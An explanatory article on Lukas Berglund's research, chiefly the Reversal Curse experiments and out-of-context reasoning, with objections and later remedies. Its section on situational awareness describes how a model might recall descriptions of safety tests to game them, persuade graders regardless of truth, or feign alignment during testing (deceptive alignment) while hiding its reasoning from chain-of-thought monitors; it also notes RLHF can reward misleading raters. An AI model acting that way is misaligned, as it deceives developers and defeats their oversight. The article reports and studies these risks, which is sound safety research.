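# Lukas Berglund on the Reversal Curse and out-of-context reasoning in language models

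## Who Lukas Berglund is and what the two papers asked

Lukas Berglund is an AI researcher and the first author of two papers from September 2023 on what large language models learn from their training text. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, showed that such a model can sometimes act on a fact that appeared only in its training data and not in the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that training a model on sentences of the form "A is B" does not make it more likely to produce A when given B. Owain Evans, then at the University of Oxford, managed both projects. The papers belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They matter to that field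 because a model that can recall how its safety tests work may be able to game them.

### Career

Both papers list Berglund under Vanderbilt University, but the work came out of MATS, a programme that gives newcomers to alignment research a mentor and their own research project. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran it at the time as SERI MATS, and its announcement for the winter of 2022, *SERI MATS Program*, lists Evans as a mentor. MATS counts 58 fellows and 17 mentors in that cohort. They worked online for six weeks and then in Berkeley, California, for two months. According to MATS's profile of Asa Cooper Stickland, a co-author of both papers, Stickland's time in the cohort with Evans led to the two publications. The programme's page on *The Reversal Curse* names Berglund, Stickland, Meg Tong and Max Kaufmann as MATS fellows.

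By November 2024 Berglund was a Technology and Security Policy fellow at RAND, an American research organisation. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) note that the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk to evaluate them, yet no standards existed for what makes an evaluation good. They propose four desiderata. Internal validity means that a result reflects the truth in the test setting rather than a flaw of method, and external validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. An evaluation is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and portable if different institutions can easily run it on their own hardware. For internal validity, they ask for evidence that test material has not leaked into the model's training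 data, a problem known as train-test contamination. Because they expected methods to date quickly, they wanted a taskforce of vetted independent researchers, inside one of the bodies that the Act creates, to keep the standards current. They also presented the proposal as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

A technical paper, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), followed in April 2025, with Berglund listed fifth of eight authors, all under the University of California, Berkeley. *AssistanceZero* studies an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. RLHF trains the model further by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Raters make mistakes, so the method can reward an assistant for misleading them. In the alternative, called an assistance game,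 the assistant shares the user's goal but isn't told what it is, and has to work it out from what the user does. The group trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. With a simulated human partner, the assistant cut the partner's actions from about 200 to 158 per house, while the finished share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%.

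### Next-token training and fine-tuning

Both 2023 papers concern autoregressive language models, which produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$. The model assigns it the probability

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the probability of each actual next token goes up. Put as a quantity to minimise, the target is the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the text.

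*The Reversal Curse* gives the example "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". The model sees the name before it predicts the description, so the sentence gives it practice in getting from the name to the description. No factor in the product is the probability of the name given the description. The sentence that begins with "The first woman to travel to space" is a different sequence with its own factors, and the formula does not tie the two sentences' probabilities together. If training on one sentence also improves the model on the other, the gain has to come from how the network generalises, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

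Pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of this training, produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers used fine-tuning as a cheaper substitute for pretraining. They invented facts that could not have been in the original data, fine-tuned base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 families on them, and tested what the models could then do. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in *Taken out of context* that their fine-tuning sets were small and artificial, and that a model may absorb a fact differently from them than from the huge and varied text of pretraining.

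### Reasoning in context and out of context

A model's context is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. In-context learning uses facts or examples in that text, while in out-of-context reasoning the model draws on facts from training and reaches a conclusion without writing out any steps.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. To reply "Camilo José Cela", the model needs to know that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, and the year appears nowhere in the text. If the model writes down the year before naming the laureate, the reasoning is in context, and the written steps are a chain of thought. Researchers call the question a two-hop task because it joins two learned facts; a one-hop task needs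 only one.

Evans defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context. The reasoning could instead happen during training or in the forward pass, the calculations through the network that produce the next token. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model has reasoned this way, because it may have memorised the answer. Evans concedes that often nobody knows for sure, and that the best researchers can do is choose questions whose answers the model is very unlikely to have memorised.

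The vocabulary dates from 2023. Evans credits Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues with the first use of "out-of-context", and *Taken out of context* with the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had studied out-of-context meta-learning, in which a model comes to rely more on the training sources that have proved accurate. *Taken out of context* considers a prompt $x$ and a training document $d$ that are related in a way that takes a good understanding of both to see. A model $M$ does "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning" if $d$ influences its output $M(x)$. For example, $d$ might be a paper that discusses a labelled dataset without giving examples, and $x$ an unlabelled item from that dataset. A model that uses the paper to help guess the label meets the definition, provided it would not have guessed the same label without the paper.

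The output alone does not show how a model produced it. A model may answer an English question in German because the prompt tells it to, which is in-context reasoning, or because its fine-tuning data contained that exact prompt with a German reply, which is memorisation. It is reasoning out of context if the only basis for answering in German is a training document that shares no keywords with the prompt.

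Evans's later definition doesn't refer to a particular document and requires only that the intermediate steps are missing, so it also covers mental arithmetic such as $28 \times (84 - (34 + (99 \times 576)))$. Berglund and his coauthors admit that their 2023 definition leaves the meaning of "sophisticated" to intuition, but it fits their purpose better because they were worried about particular documents, those that describe safety tests.

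### Situational awareness and safety tests

The worry turns on situational awareness, a notion that *Taken out of context* takes over from Ajeya Cotra and from Richard Ngo and colleagues. On the paper's definition, a model M is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. M knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like M, about as well as a human machine-learning engineer does.
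2. M can recognise which of these stages it is currently in, wherever the stages differ enough to tell apart.
3. This knowledge is self-locating, meaning that M applies it to itself.

The third condition is the least familiar, and the authors explain it with an analogy from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He may read that Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Pitt. Similarly, a model could know a lot about how developers test models but not use that knowledge because it doesn't know that it is one of those models.

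Developers test a model's behaviour before they release it, and the pretraining data includes descriptions of such tests in academic papers, GitHub code and tweets. This is a subtler form of train-test contamination than the usual leak of questions and answers, because the data may describe a test without including any of its items. The concern is that a model able to recognise the test and recall the description could pass on its first encounter. It might exploit a flaw in the test, for instance by writing answers that persuade its particular graders, whether or not the answers are true. Or it might act exactly as an aligned model would during the test and change its behaviour afterwards, which the literature calls deceptive alignment. Either way, the developers would see a good score and have no sign that the test had failed.

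For this to become dangerous, the model must have goals that conflict with its developers' goals and be able to plan over long periods. Berglund and colleagues tested for neither. The developers must also underestimate how much the model knows about its situation. Finally, the model must reason without writing out its steps, because people monitoring a chain of thought could catch the plan much more easily. That is why the group chose to measure reasoning without written steps.

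They wanted to forecast situational awareness, because they judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 met neither the second condition nor the third and so had little awareness to measure directly. Testing a simpler ability that awareness depends on, and that improves gradually with model size, could give earlier warning. It is uncertain how much warning, because they call out-of-context reasoning only "plausibly" necessary for situational awareness to emerge in pretrained models, and they accept that even a near-perfect score on their tests would not imply a dangerous form of it. They also had no firm view on whether pretraining alone could produce self-locating knowledge, since it rewards models for predicting human documents, not for making accurate statements about themselves. But they thought it plausible that a detailed enough internal picture of the world would eventually include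 the model itself.

### Who did what, and how the second paper began

Berglund is listed first on *Taken out of context* by chance. Berglund, Stickland, Mikita Balesni, Kaufmann and Tong contributed equally, and the paper lists them in random order. Tong designed the central chatbot experiments and ran the first of them. Stickland ran the version that joins two documents, Balesni the experiment on reliable sources, and Tomasz Korbak the one on reinforcement learning. Berglund's experiments either stayed unpublished or went into the second paper. Evans was the main writer. Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, contributed the key concepts on situational awareness, although the paper credits all its authors with a part in the conceptual groundwork. The argument about safety tests should therefore be credited to the group rather than to Berglund in particular.

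Balesni and Stickland discovered the Reversal Curse while working on that first project. After fine-tuning on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not supply Smith's name when prompted with the office and year. *Taken out of context* describes this "Curse of Reversal" in its discussion of limitations and cites a manuscript in preparation. For that manuscript, Berglund designed and ran Experiment 1, on invented celebrities, and Experiment 2, on real celebrities and their parents, and did a significant part of the writing. Balesni and Stickland built the initial version of Experiment 3. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and separately Roger Grosse and colleagues, found the same effect by other methods at about the same time, and Evans counts both groups as co-discoverers. Berglund and colleagues published the paper in 2024 at ICLR, another large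 machine-learning conference.

If A is B, then B is A. A model such as GPT-4 makes this inference well when the first statement is in its context, and Berglund and colleagues asked whether training on the first statement has the same effect. They could not directly check what a model had inferred. Models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true, so a model could make the inference and still not produce it when asked. They relied instead on the fact that people often vary the order of a sentence, which makes a body of text that contains "A is B" more likely than other text to contain "B is A". Suppose a model has learned this pattern and is then trained on a name $n$ followed by a description $d$. When the description comes first, the model should give $n$ at least a somewhat higher probability than a random name $n_r$, so that $P(n \mid d) > P(n_r \mid d)$. A model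 has the Reversal Curse if the probability of the true name is no higher than that of the random one.

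## The Reversal Curse experiments: invented celebrities and real parents

In two of the three Reversal Curse experiments, the researchers trained models on invented material, so they knew the order in which a model had seen each fact. The other experiment used real facts, so its results are harder to interpret.

### Experiment 1: invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of invented names and descriptions, with each description meant to fit only one person. One training sentence is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They randomly divided the pairs into three subsets of 30 facts. In one subset the name always came first, and in another the description did. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, and served only as extra training material. They hoped the model would learn from it that facts often come in both orders,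 and apply this to the facts it had seen in one order.

Each fact also came in 30 paraphrases, because the group's earlier project had found that many wordings of a fact help a model to generalise from it. The paraphrases kept the order of the original sentence. With 60 documents for each fact in the both-orders subset, the total came to 3,600 short documents, none of which mentioned more than one celebrity. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on this set and then tested them with ten new phrasings per fact, or 600 prompts in all. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

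| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model clearly learned the facts. After training on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", it nearly always gave the name when a new question contained the description. The 50.0% figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, the model almost never succeeded and did worse than picking one of the 30 names at random, which would have been right about 3.3% of the time.

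Training might have made the right name more likely without making it the model's top answer, and an exact-match score would miss this. The researchers therefore also compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong name, as their definition of the Reversal Curse requires. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they prompted the model with the description in ten phrasings and averaged each name's log-probability. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of 30 averages had different means, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether they came from different distributions.

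Three fine-tuning runs at each of four model sizes gave 12 such comparisons, and neither test found a significant difference in any of them. In all but one run, the mean log-probabilities for the correct name and the random name were both between −9 and −11.5. A log-probability of −10.5 is about one chance in 36,000. Thirty names is a small sample and could hide a weak effect, but the means are no evidence of one, since the random name had a slightly higher mean in 11 of the 12 runs.

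Berglund and his co-authors acknowledge that a negative result like this is difficult to prove, because some other set-up might have worked. They got the same result with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, across 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, and in a similar sweep on Llama-7B. Rewriting the data as questions and answers and training for up to 20 passes made no difference. Neither did a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each. On that dataset, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% on both reversed tests.

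They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the network unchanged and learns artificial inputs to put in front of the prompt. After prompt tuning on 30 wordings of the Daphne Barrington fact, Llama-7B predicted the name no better from the right description than from an unrelated one. This check is weak evidence because it covers only one fact, and so is the check on the larger dataset, which was a single run of the smallest GPT-3. The lack of improvement in larger models is stronger evidence, because a weak but real ability would probably have grown with model size.

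The same GPT-3 models could get from "A is B" to "B is A" when the fact was in the prompt. The researchers gave them three worked examples, then a statement in one order and a question in the other. Every model scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. The failure therefore lies in what the models retain from training. This control is easier than the main test, though, because the model only has to pick the answer out of the prompt.

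### Experiment 2: real celebrities and their parents

In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

To see how common this was, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. Since it might correctly name the celebrity's sibling, they asked about each parent ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. That happened for 33% of the pairs.

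The paper also gives GPT-4's score on the child question as 28%. This appears to be the average share of correct answers over the ten tries, the measure used for GPT-3.5 in the same chart. Such an average is lower than a count of pairs with at least one correct answer, so the two figures are compatible.

The 79% and 33% figures describe different sets of questions. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the comparison on those pairs is 100% against 33%. Choosing pairs this way builds in a gap. Suppose GPT-4 could answer a random half of the questions in each direction, with no connection between the two halves. On pairs chosen because it could name the parent, it would still fail half of the reversed questions. Pairs chosen because it could name the child would show the opposite gap. A fair measurement would need pairs chosen independently of which questions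 GPT-4 can answer.

Another difficulty is that most of these parents are far less famous than their children, and a model may know less about obscure people. A reader of the paper compared the task to a database search. To find Tom Cruise's mother, one looks up the most famous Tom Cruise, but to find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, one has to go through everyone called Mary Lee Pfeiffer and notice that one of them has a famous child. Berglund and his coauthors hypothesize that the training data contain fewer sentences in which the parent comes before the celebrity. That would fit the Reversal Curse, but they could not check it without access to the data. They say that Experiment 2 is not a direct test and that its conclusions are tentative.

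Berglund and his coauthors addressed one alternative explanation. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could have made it less likely to answer questions about celebrities' parents. The Llama-1 base models had no such training, and all of them were also much better at naming a celebrity's parent than naming the parent's child.

The failure also depended on the prompt. In a note to their post on the AI Alignment Forum, Berglund, Tong and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 can sometimes get the Tom Cruise example right with different prompts. They expected it to fail reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. One prompt that usually worked told GPT-4 to list some celebrities and their mothers before answering. This is consistent with the Reversal Curse, because the model first recalls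 the fact from celebrity to mother and then reverses it in context. But the claim that GPT-4 cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son holds only for a direct question.

### Experiment 3: reversed instructions

In the third experiment, the researchers replaced descriptions of people with instructions for answering particular questions. They fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions in one of two orders, with either the question or its answer first. The test prompts contained only the question, so the question-first instructions matched the order of the test.

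Models trained on the matching order answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly. With the reversed order, accuracy stayed below 7%. The researchers swept training settings on models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, then trained each size five more times for 20 passes with its best settings. Accuracy on the reversed order fluctuated between 0% and 7% throughout.

Even 7% is probably not a sign of partial success. The answers were related in meaning to the questions, so a model could get a few right by reusing a suitable answer from its training. Experiment 3 adds to Experiment 1 because the order effect also appears when the model learns instructions rather than statements of identity.

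### How the claim changed between 2023 and 2024

In their September 2023 abstract, Berglund and colleagues wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". They dropped the phrase from the abstract published at ICLR in 2024 and added that models can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in context.

The later wording fits the evidence better, because a model that reverses a fact in its prompt can evidently make the deduction. The body of the 2023 version already made this point and called the link to logic "a simplification of the full picture". Both abstracts claim that the models fail to generalise a common pattern in their training data, where facts often appear in both orders. Experiment 1 tests that claim directly.

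The opening example changed as well. The 2023 abstract used "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", and a reader of the linguistics blog Language Log pointed out that this is true only if the count starts with the Federal Republic. Counting from 1871, the ninth chancellor was Friedrich Ebert. The 2024 abstract uses Valentina Tereshkova, the only person who fits the description "the first woman in space".

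### Objections and replies

Much of the public argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, where Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the paper's introduction and replied to comments. Several readers there and on Language Log objected that "A is B" often does not imply "B is A", as with "an apple is red" or "Socrates is a man". Perhaps a model should not automatically reverse such sentences.

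This objection applies more to the slogan than to the experiment. The sentences in Experiment 1 use "the director of" or "the composer of", and the definite article implies that only one person fits. Berglund and his coauthors also replied that their test does not require the reversal to be certain. If a model treated "A is B" as even weak evidence for "B is A", the right name should have become somewhat more probable, and it did not. One of them added that a model should connect B with A even when the relation goes only one way. If A is B's mother, then B probably knows A, and sentences that begin with B will sometimes later mention A.

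The reader who had raised the apple example then accepted that a good model would reverse sentences about chancellors and composers, but thought that people do this by knowing what a chancellor or a composer is, not by applying a general rule about the word "is". That may well be right about people. It is a less convincing explanation of GPT-3's failure, because GPT-3 can reverse the same sentences when they are in its prompt.

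A more serious objection was that Experiment 1 shows a limit of fine-tuning rather than of language models. GPT-3 has already learned in pretraining that "Daphne Barrington" is not a known person, and a few thousand short documents may not be enough to undo that. The commenter predicted that order would matter less, and perhaps not at all, if the facts were part of a strong model's pretraining. Berglund and his coauthors expected the Reversal Curse to appear with pretraining too. They cited Experiment 2 and a separate study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that estimated which training documents influence a pretrained model's answers. Experiment 2 is weak support for the reasons above, so in 2023 their reply depended mostly on the study by Grosse's group.

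The same commenter suggested adding more context, such as a second sentence beginning with "She" after the title of Barrington's film. The authors answered that such a text contains the fact in both orders, so the Reversal Curse would no longer apply. When readers asked why they had not simply trained on reversed text, the authors agreed that it would probably work but said they wanted to find out whether a model could infer "B is A" without seeing any document in which B comes before A.

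Andrew Mayne, a writer and prompt engineer, disputed the training method in *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (2023) and reported better results from formatting the data differently. OpenAI's fine-tuning service took each document as a prompt and a completion, and the researchers had split their sentences between the two. Mayne left the prompt empty, put the whole text in the completion, and trained GPT-3.5 on an invented fact about Tom Cruise. The model could then sometimes produce the name when given the invented description.

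The authors replied that they had trained on the prompt as well as the completion, as their appendix states, so the split mattered less than Mayne supposed. They also noted that Mayne had used only one name. Training on many sentences about Tom Cruise may make a model more likely to say "Tom Cruise" whatever the description. Experiment 1 guards against this by including a comparison with a random name, which Mayne's test lacked. One author did agree that Tom Cruise was a poor example because his mother goes by more than one name, which the group had not known when it published the paper. Mayne was not persuaded and later, in *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication*, used the paper as an example of researchers who claim a fundamental limitation without working enough with the models or attacking their own conclusions. The number of variations in Experiment 1 weakens the charge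 that they did not attack their own conclusions, though the charge has more force against Experiment 2.

Other readers accepted the result but questioned whether it mattered. One argued that few people want to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and that if they did, the training data would contain the answer in that order. The authors largely agreed. They did not think the curse was a strong obstacle to performance, since nobody had noticed it before, and they expected most important facts to appear in both orders. But they made an exception for original research, which may depend on facts too new or too neglected for people to have written about them in both orders.

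Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of neural networks, drew a much stronger conclusion. He called the result elegant and linked it to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that anyone able to think of A in relation to B should also be able to think of B in relation to A, and that neural networks did not guarantee this. Marcus had made a related argument in a 2001 book. On this view, the Reversal Curse is another case of a network failing outside its training examples because it has no explicit variables to reason with. Marcus wrote that a system with such a flaw has "no business running all the world's software".

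The in-context results count against this reading. Evans had told Marcus about them, and Marcus replied that a user should not have to put the fact in the prompt to get the answer. That is a fair complaint about the product, but in making it Marcus concedes that the network can relate B to A when the fact is in the prompt. In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, jbetker (2023) suggested that the curse concerns how models look up knowledge, not whether they can reason. This explanation fits the three experiments better than a general inability to handle symmetric relations does, although the experiments do not show how the look-up works.

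### Forward and backward recall in people

People also recall some things more easily in one direction. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and many psychological studies of memory for sequences have found the same asymmetry. In a 1995 study by Shu-Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky, changes to the visual and spatial layout of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms. Research on other primates indicates that they often fail to reverse an association learned in one order.

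Berglund and colleagues say it is unclear how the human effects relate to the Reversal Curse. They know of no human case as stark as Experiment 1, where the models showed no ability to generalise to the reverse order. The tasks also differ, because reciting a list backwards means reproducing a whole sequence, whereas naming a film's director takes a single association.

In the LessWrong discussion, one of the authors guessed that people, like models, may learn in one direction, but that they tend to go over a two-way fact in both orders when memorising it, as a language student does by repeating "casa, house, casa, house". A model in ordinary training sees both orders only if the text contains them. Another participant proposed testing people directly by asking one large group to name Tom Cruise's mother and a different group to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The groups would have to be separate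 because anyone who heard the first question would have the answer to the second in mind, much like a model with the fact in its prompt. Marcus thought the comparison with people was irrelevant, since nobody would excuse a calculator for making the mistakes that people make.

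## Later tests, explanations and remedies for the Reversal Curse

The most serious objection to Experiment 1 was that its result might reflect only a limit of fine-tuning. The two groups that independently found the order effect in 2023 both studied pretraining.

### Evidence from pretraining

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much one extra training document would raise or lower the probability of a given answer. The group looked for the documents that most raised the probability of "George Washington" as the continuation of "The first President of the United States was". The wording of these documents varied, but the phrase about the first president consistently came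 before the name.

To test the pattern, they wrote documents about an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Paraphrases had a high influence as long as the name came last. Sentences that began with the name had much less influence. Deleting the words about the presidency from these sentences made no difference, so their influence came only from the string "Zorald Pfaff", and the model had learned nothing usable from them about who held the office.

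Translation showed the same pattern. When the target was an English text followed by its Mandarin translation, the most influential documents mostly had the English first. Swapping the two languages cut their influence by a factor of ten or more, according to the paper, though in the one pair printed in full the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around a model's final parameters. A model might learn to generalise across word orders through some longer process that the approximation misses.

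Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided that problem by training models from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography that began with the person's name, followed by facts such as birth date, university and employer. For half of the people, the training data also included reversed questions with answers, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain town, so the models had plenty of practice with the form of the question.

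Accuracy was close to zero on the other half of the people, even when the question supplied all six facts and asked only for a first name from a list of 400. Using larger models, training on up to five million people and adding many rewordings of each biography did not help. Accuracy improved only when some of the facts came before the name in the training text.

These experiments used small models trained on artificial text, but they address the objection about fine-tuning fairly directly. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*, whose sentences nearly always appear in one order. Given a sentence, the model produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%. They offer this only as an illustration, since they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

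### Why one order does not train the other

Training on "A is B" lowers the loss $-\log q(B \mid A)$, where $q$ stands for the model's probabilities, but it does not train $q(A \mid B)$. In principle, the forward knowledge would still be enough. Suppose a system kept a single joint distribution $p(n, d)$ over which name $n$ goes with which description $d$. Bayes' rule would then supply the reverse:

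$$p(n \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid n)\,p(n)}{\sum_{n'} p(d \mid n')\,p(n')}.$$

If 30 names are equally likely, and the description has probability 0.5 given the right name and 0.001 given each of the other 29, then the probability of the right name given the description is $0.5 / (0.5 + 29 \times 0.001)$, or about 0.95.

A next-token model gets $q(n \mid d)$ by running the description through the network, not by this calculation, and the training loss does not penalize disagreement with the formula. If the training text always puts the name before the description, the model's answer to the reversed question does not affect the loss.

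The model defines a consistent distribution over ordered texts, and Bayes' rule holds for it. But the rule gives the probability that A came first in a sentence that ends with B. Answering the reversed question requires a different probability, that of A coming next in a text that begins with B.

The gradients show the same asymmetry. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work them out for a network with one attention layer, building on an earlier proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues. Let $Y_{B,A}$ be the weight with which token A in the context supports B as the next token, and let $\beta_A$ be the share of the network's attention that falls on A. For the loss $L$ on the forward sentence,

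$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -\beta_A\,\bigl(1 - q(B \mid A)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} = 0.$$

Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so it raises $Y_{B,A}$ and does not change $Y_{A,B}$. If the text has only two tokens and these weights start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at one over the vocabulary size, which is chance level.

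In a deep network, unlike a simple table of weights, an update for one sentence could in principle improve its reverse. Berglund and colleagues sketch why this does not seem to happen. An update on "A is B" may store information about B in the network's representation of A. Storing information about A in the representation of B would also be sensible, but the gradient depends only on the present prediction of B and not on any later need to recall A. Grosse and colleagues suggest a further reason. A network uses its lower layers to represent the words in its input and its upper layers to work out the words it is about to predict. These layers have separate parameters, so learning to predict the name George Washington does not directly change how the network processes that name as input.

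### The Identity Bridge

If the loss doesn't determine how a model answers in the reverse direction, other training data might. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that other data can do this in a simplified model. The model has one attention layer, takes an entity and a relation as input, attends equally to both, and outputs another entity. It represents the reverse relation, such as "wife", as the exact negative of the forward relation, "husband".

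When the model has been trained only on forward facts and is given B and the reverse relation, it scores the correct A exactly the same as every other candidate. The group's remedy, which it calls an identity bridge, is to add training statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The correct A then scores strictly higher than every alternative, although no training example leads from B to A. Both results are theorems that assume the underlying optimisation problem has a single solution.

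It may seem odd that statements with no information can help. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent on this model tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A stripped-down case with one pair of entities gives the idea. Let the columns stand for the inputs A and B and the rows for the outputs A and B:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

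The 1 at the lower left is the forward fact, and $x$ is the reverse, which the data don't specify. The matrix on the left has a nuclear norm of $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$. The matrix on the right adds the identity statements as 1s on its diagonal. Its norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the solution with the smallest norm includes the reversed fact.

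The simple version did not work in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 made-up couples. With "The name of Alice is Alice" in the data, the model never learned the reversal and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. A version with three kinds of statement raised accuracy on the question of who Bob's wife is from zero to about 50%. The first kind, which appeared six times for each couple, gave the name of Alice's husband as Bob. The other two gave the wife of Alice's husband as Alice and the name of Bob as Bob.

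The group proves that, for its one-layer model, reversal in this form is a case of out-of-context reasoning. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and the model has to apply to Bob what it has learned about the wife of "Alice's husband". This makes the remedy less surprising, because the model is trained to get to Alice from "Alice's husband", which is another description of Bob. So far, the Identity Bridge is more useful as evidence about the cause of the curse than as a practical remedy, because its accuracy depends heavily on the setup. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% for names of three tokens. It also varied between 12% and 55% with the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small.

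### When fine-tuned models do generalise

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities of Experiment 1 and then gave them open and multiple-choice questions. After name-first training, the models could not answer an open question that gave the description and asked for the name. Their replies contained 0.3% to 3.9% of the words in the right answer. Yet they chose the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time.

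This is probably because the options let a model work forwards. It can recall the description that goes with each listed name and compare it with the description in the question. When Lin and colleagues told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, that fact usually began with a name.

Models can't do this after description-first training, and their multiple-choice scores fell to between 22% and 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The same models scored 85% to 94% on open questions that asked for the name. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but chose Xavier Pendleton when given four names. A loose association between name and description cannot explain the successes after name-first training, since it should have helped equally after description-first training. The results fit the earlier suggestion that the curse is a problem of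 looking facts up.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that reversal is one of several such failures. Part of their test material is a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Fine-tuned models had trouble with reversals and with syllogisms, which join two learned facts. Models generalised much more flexibly when the facts were in the context. To address the failures of fine-tuning, the group had a model read the whole training set in context and write additional training statements.

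That repair helps only with the facts it is applied to. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tried it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested the model on a second set of facts for which they had added no extra statements. The model did no better on those facts than after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Reverse training

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the missing order. The probability of a text can be factored in either direction, so a model can also learn to predict each word from the words after it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. A plain reversal turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which does not teach a model to write the name normally. They therefore also tried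 keeping names intact, and cutting the text into random segments and reversing the order of the segments but not the words within them.

They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 on facts about invented celebrities. With random segments of up to 25 tokens, accuracy on reversed name-first facts rose from 0% to 99.0%. On reversed description-first facts, where the model has to produce a whole description, it rose from 4.0% to 70.0%. Keeping only names intact gave 89.7% and 6.0% respectively, which suggests that the segments must be long enough to contain whatever the model must later produce.

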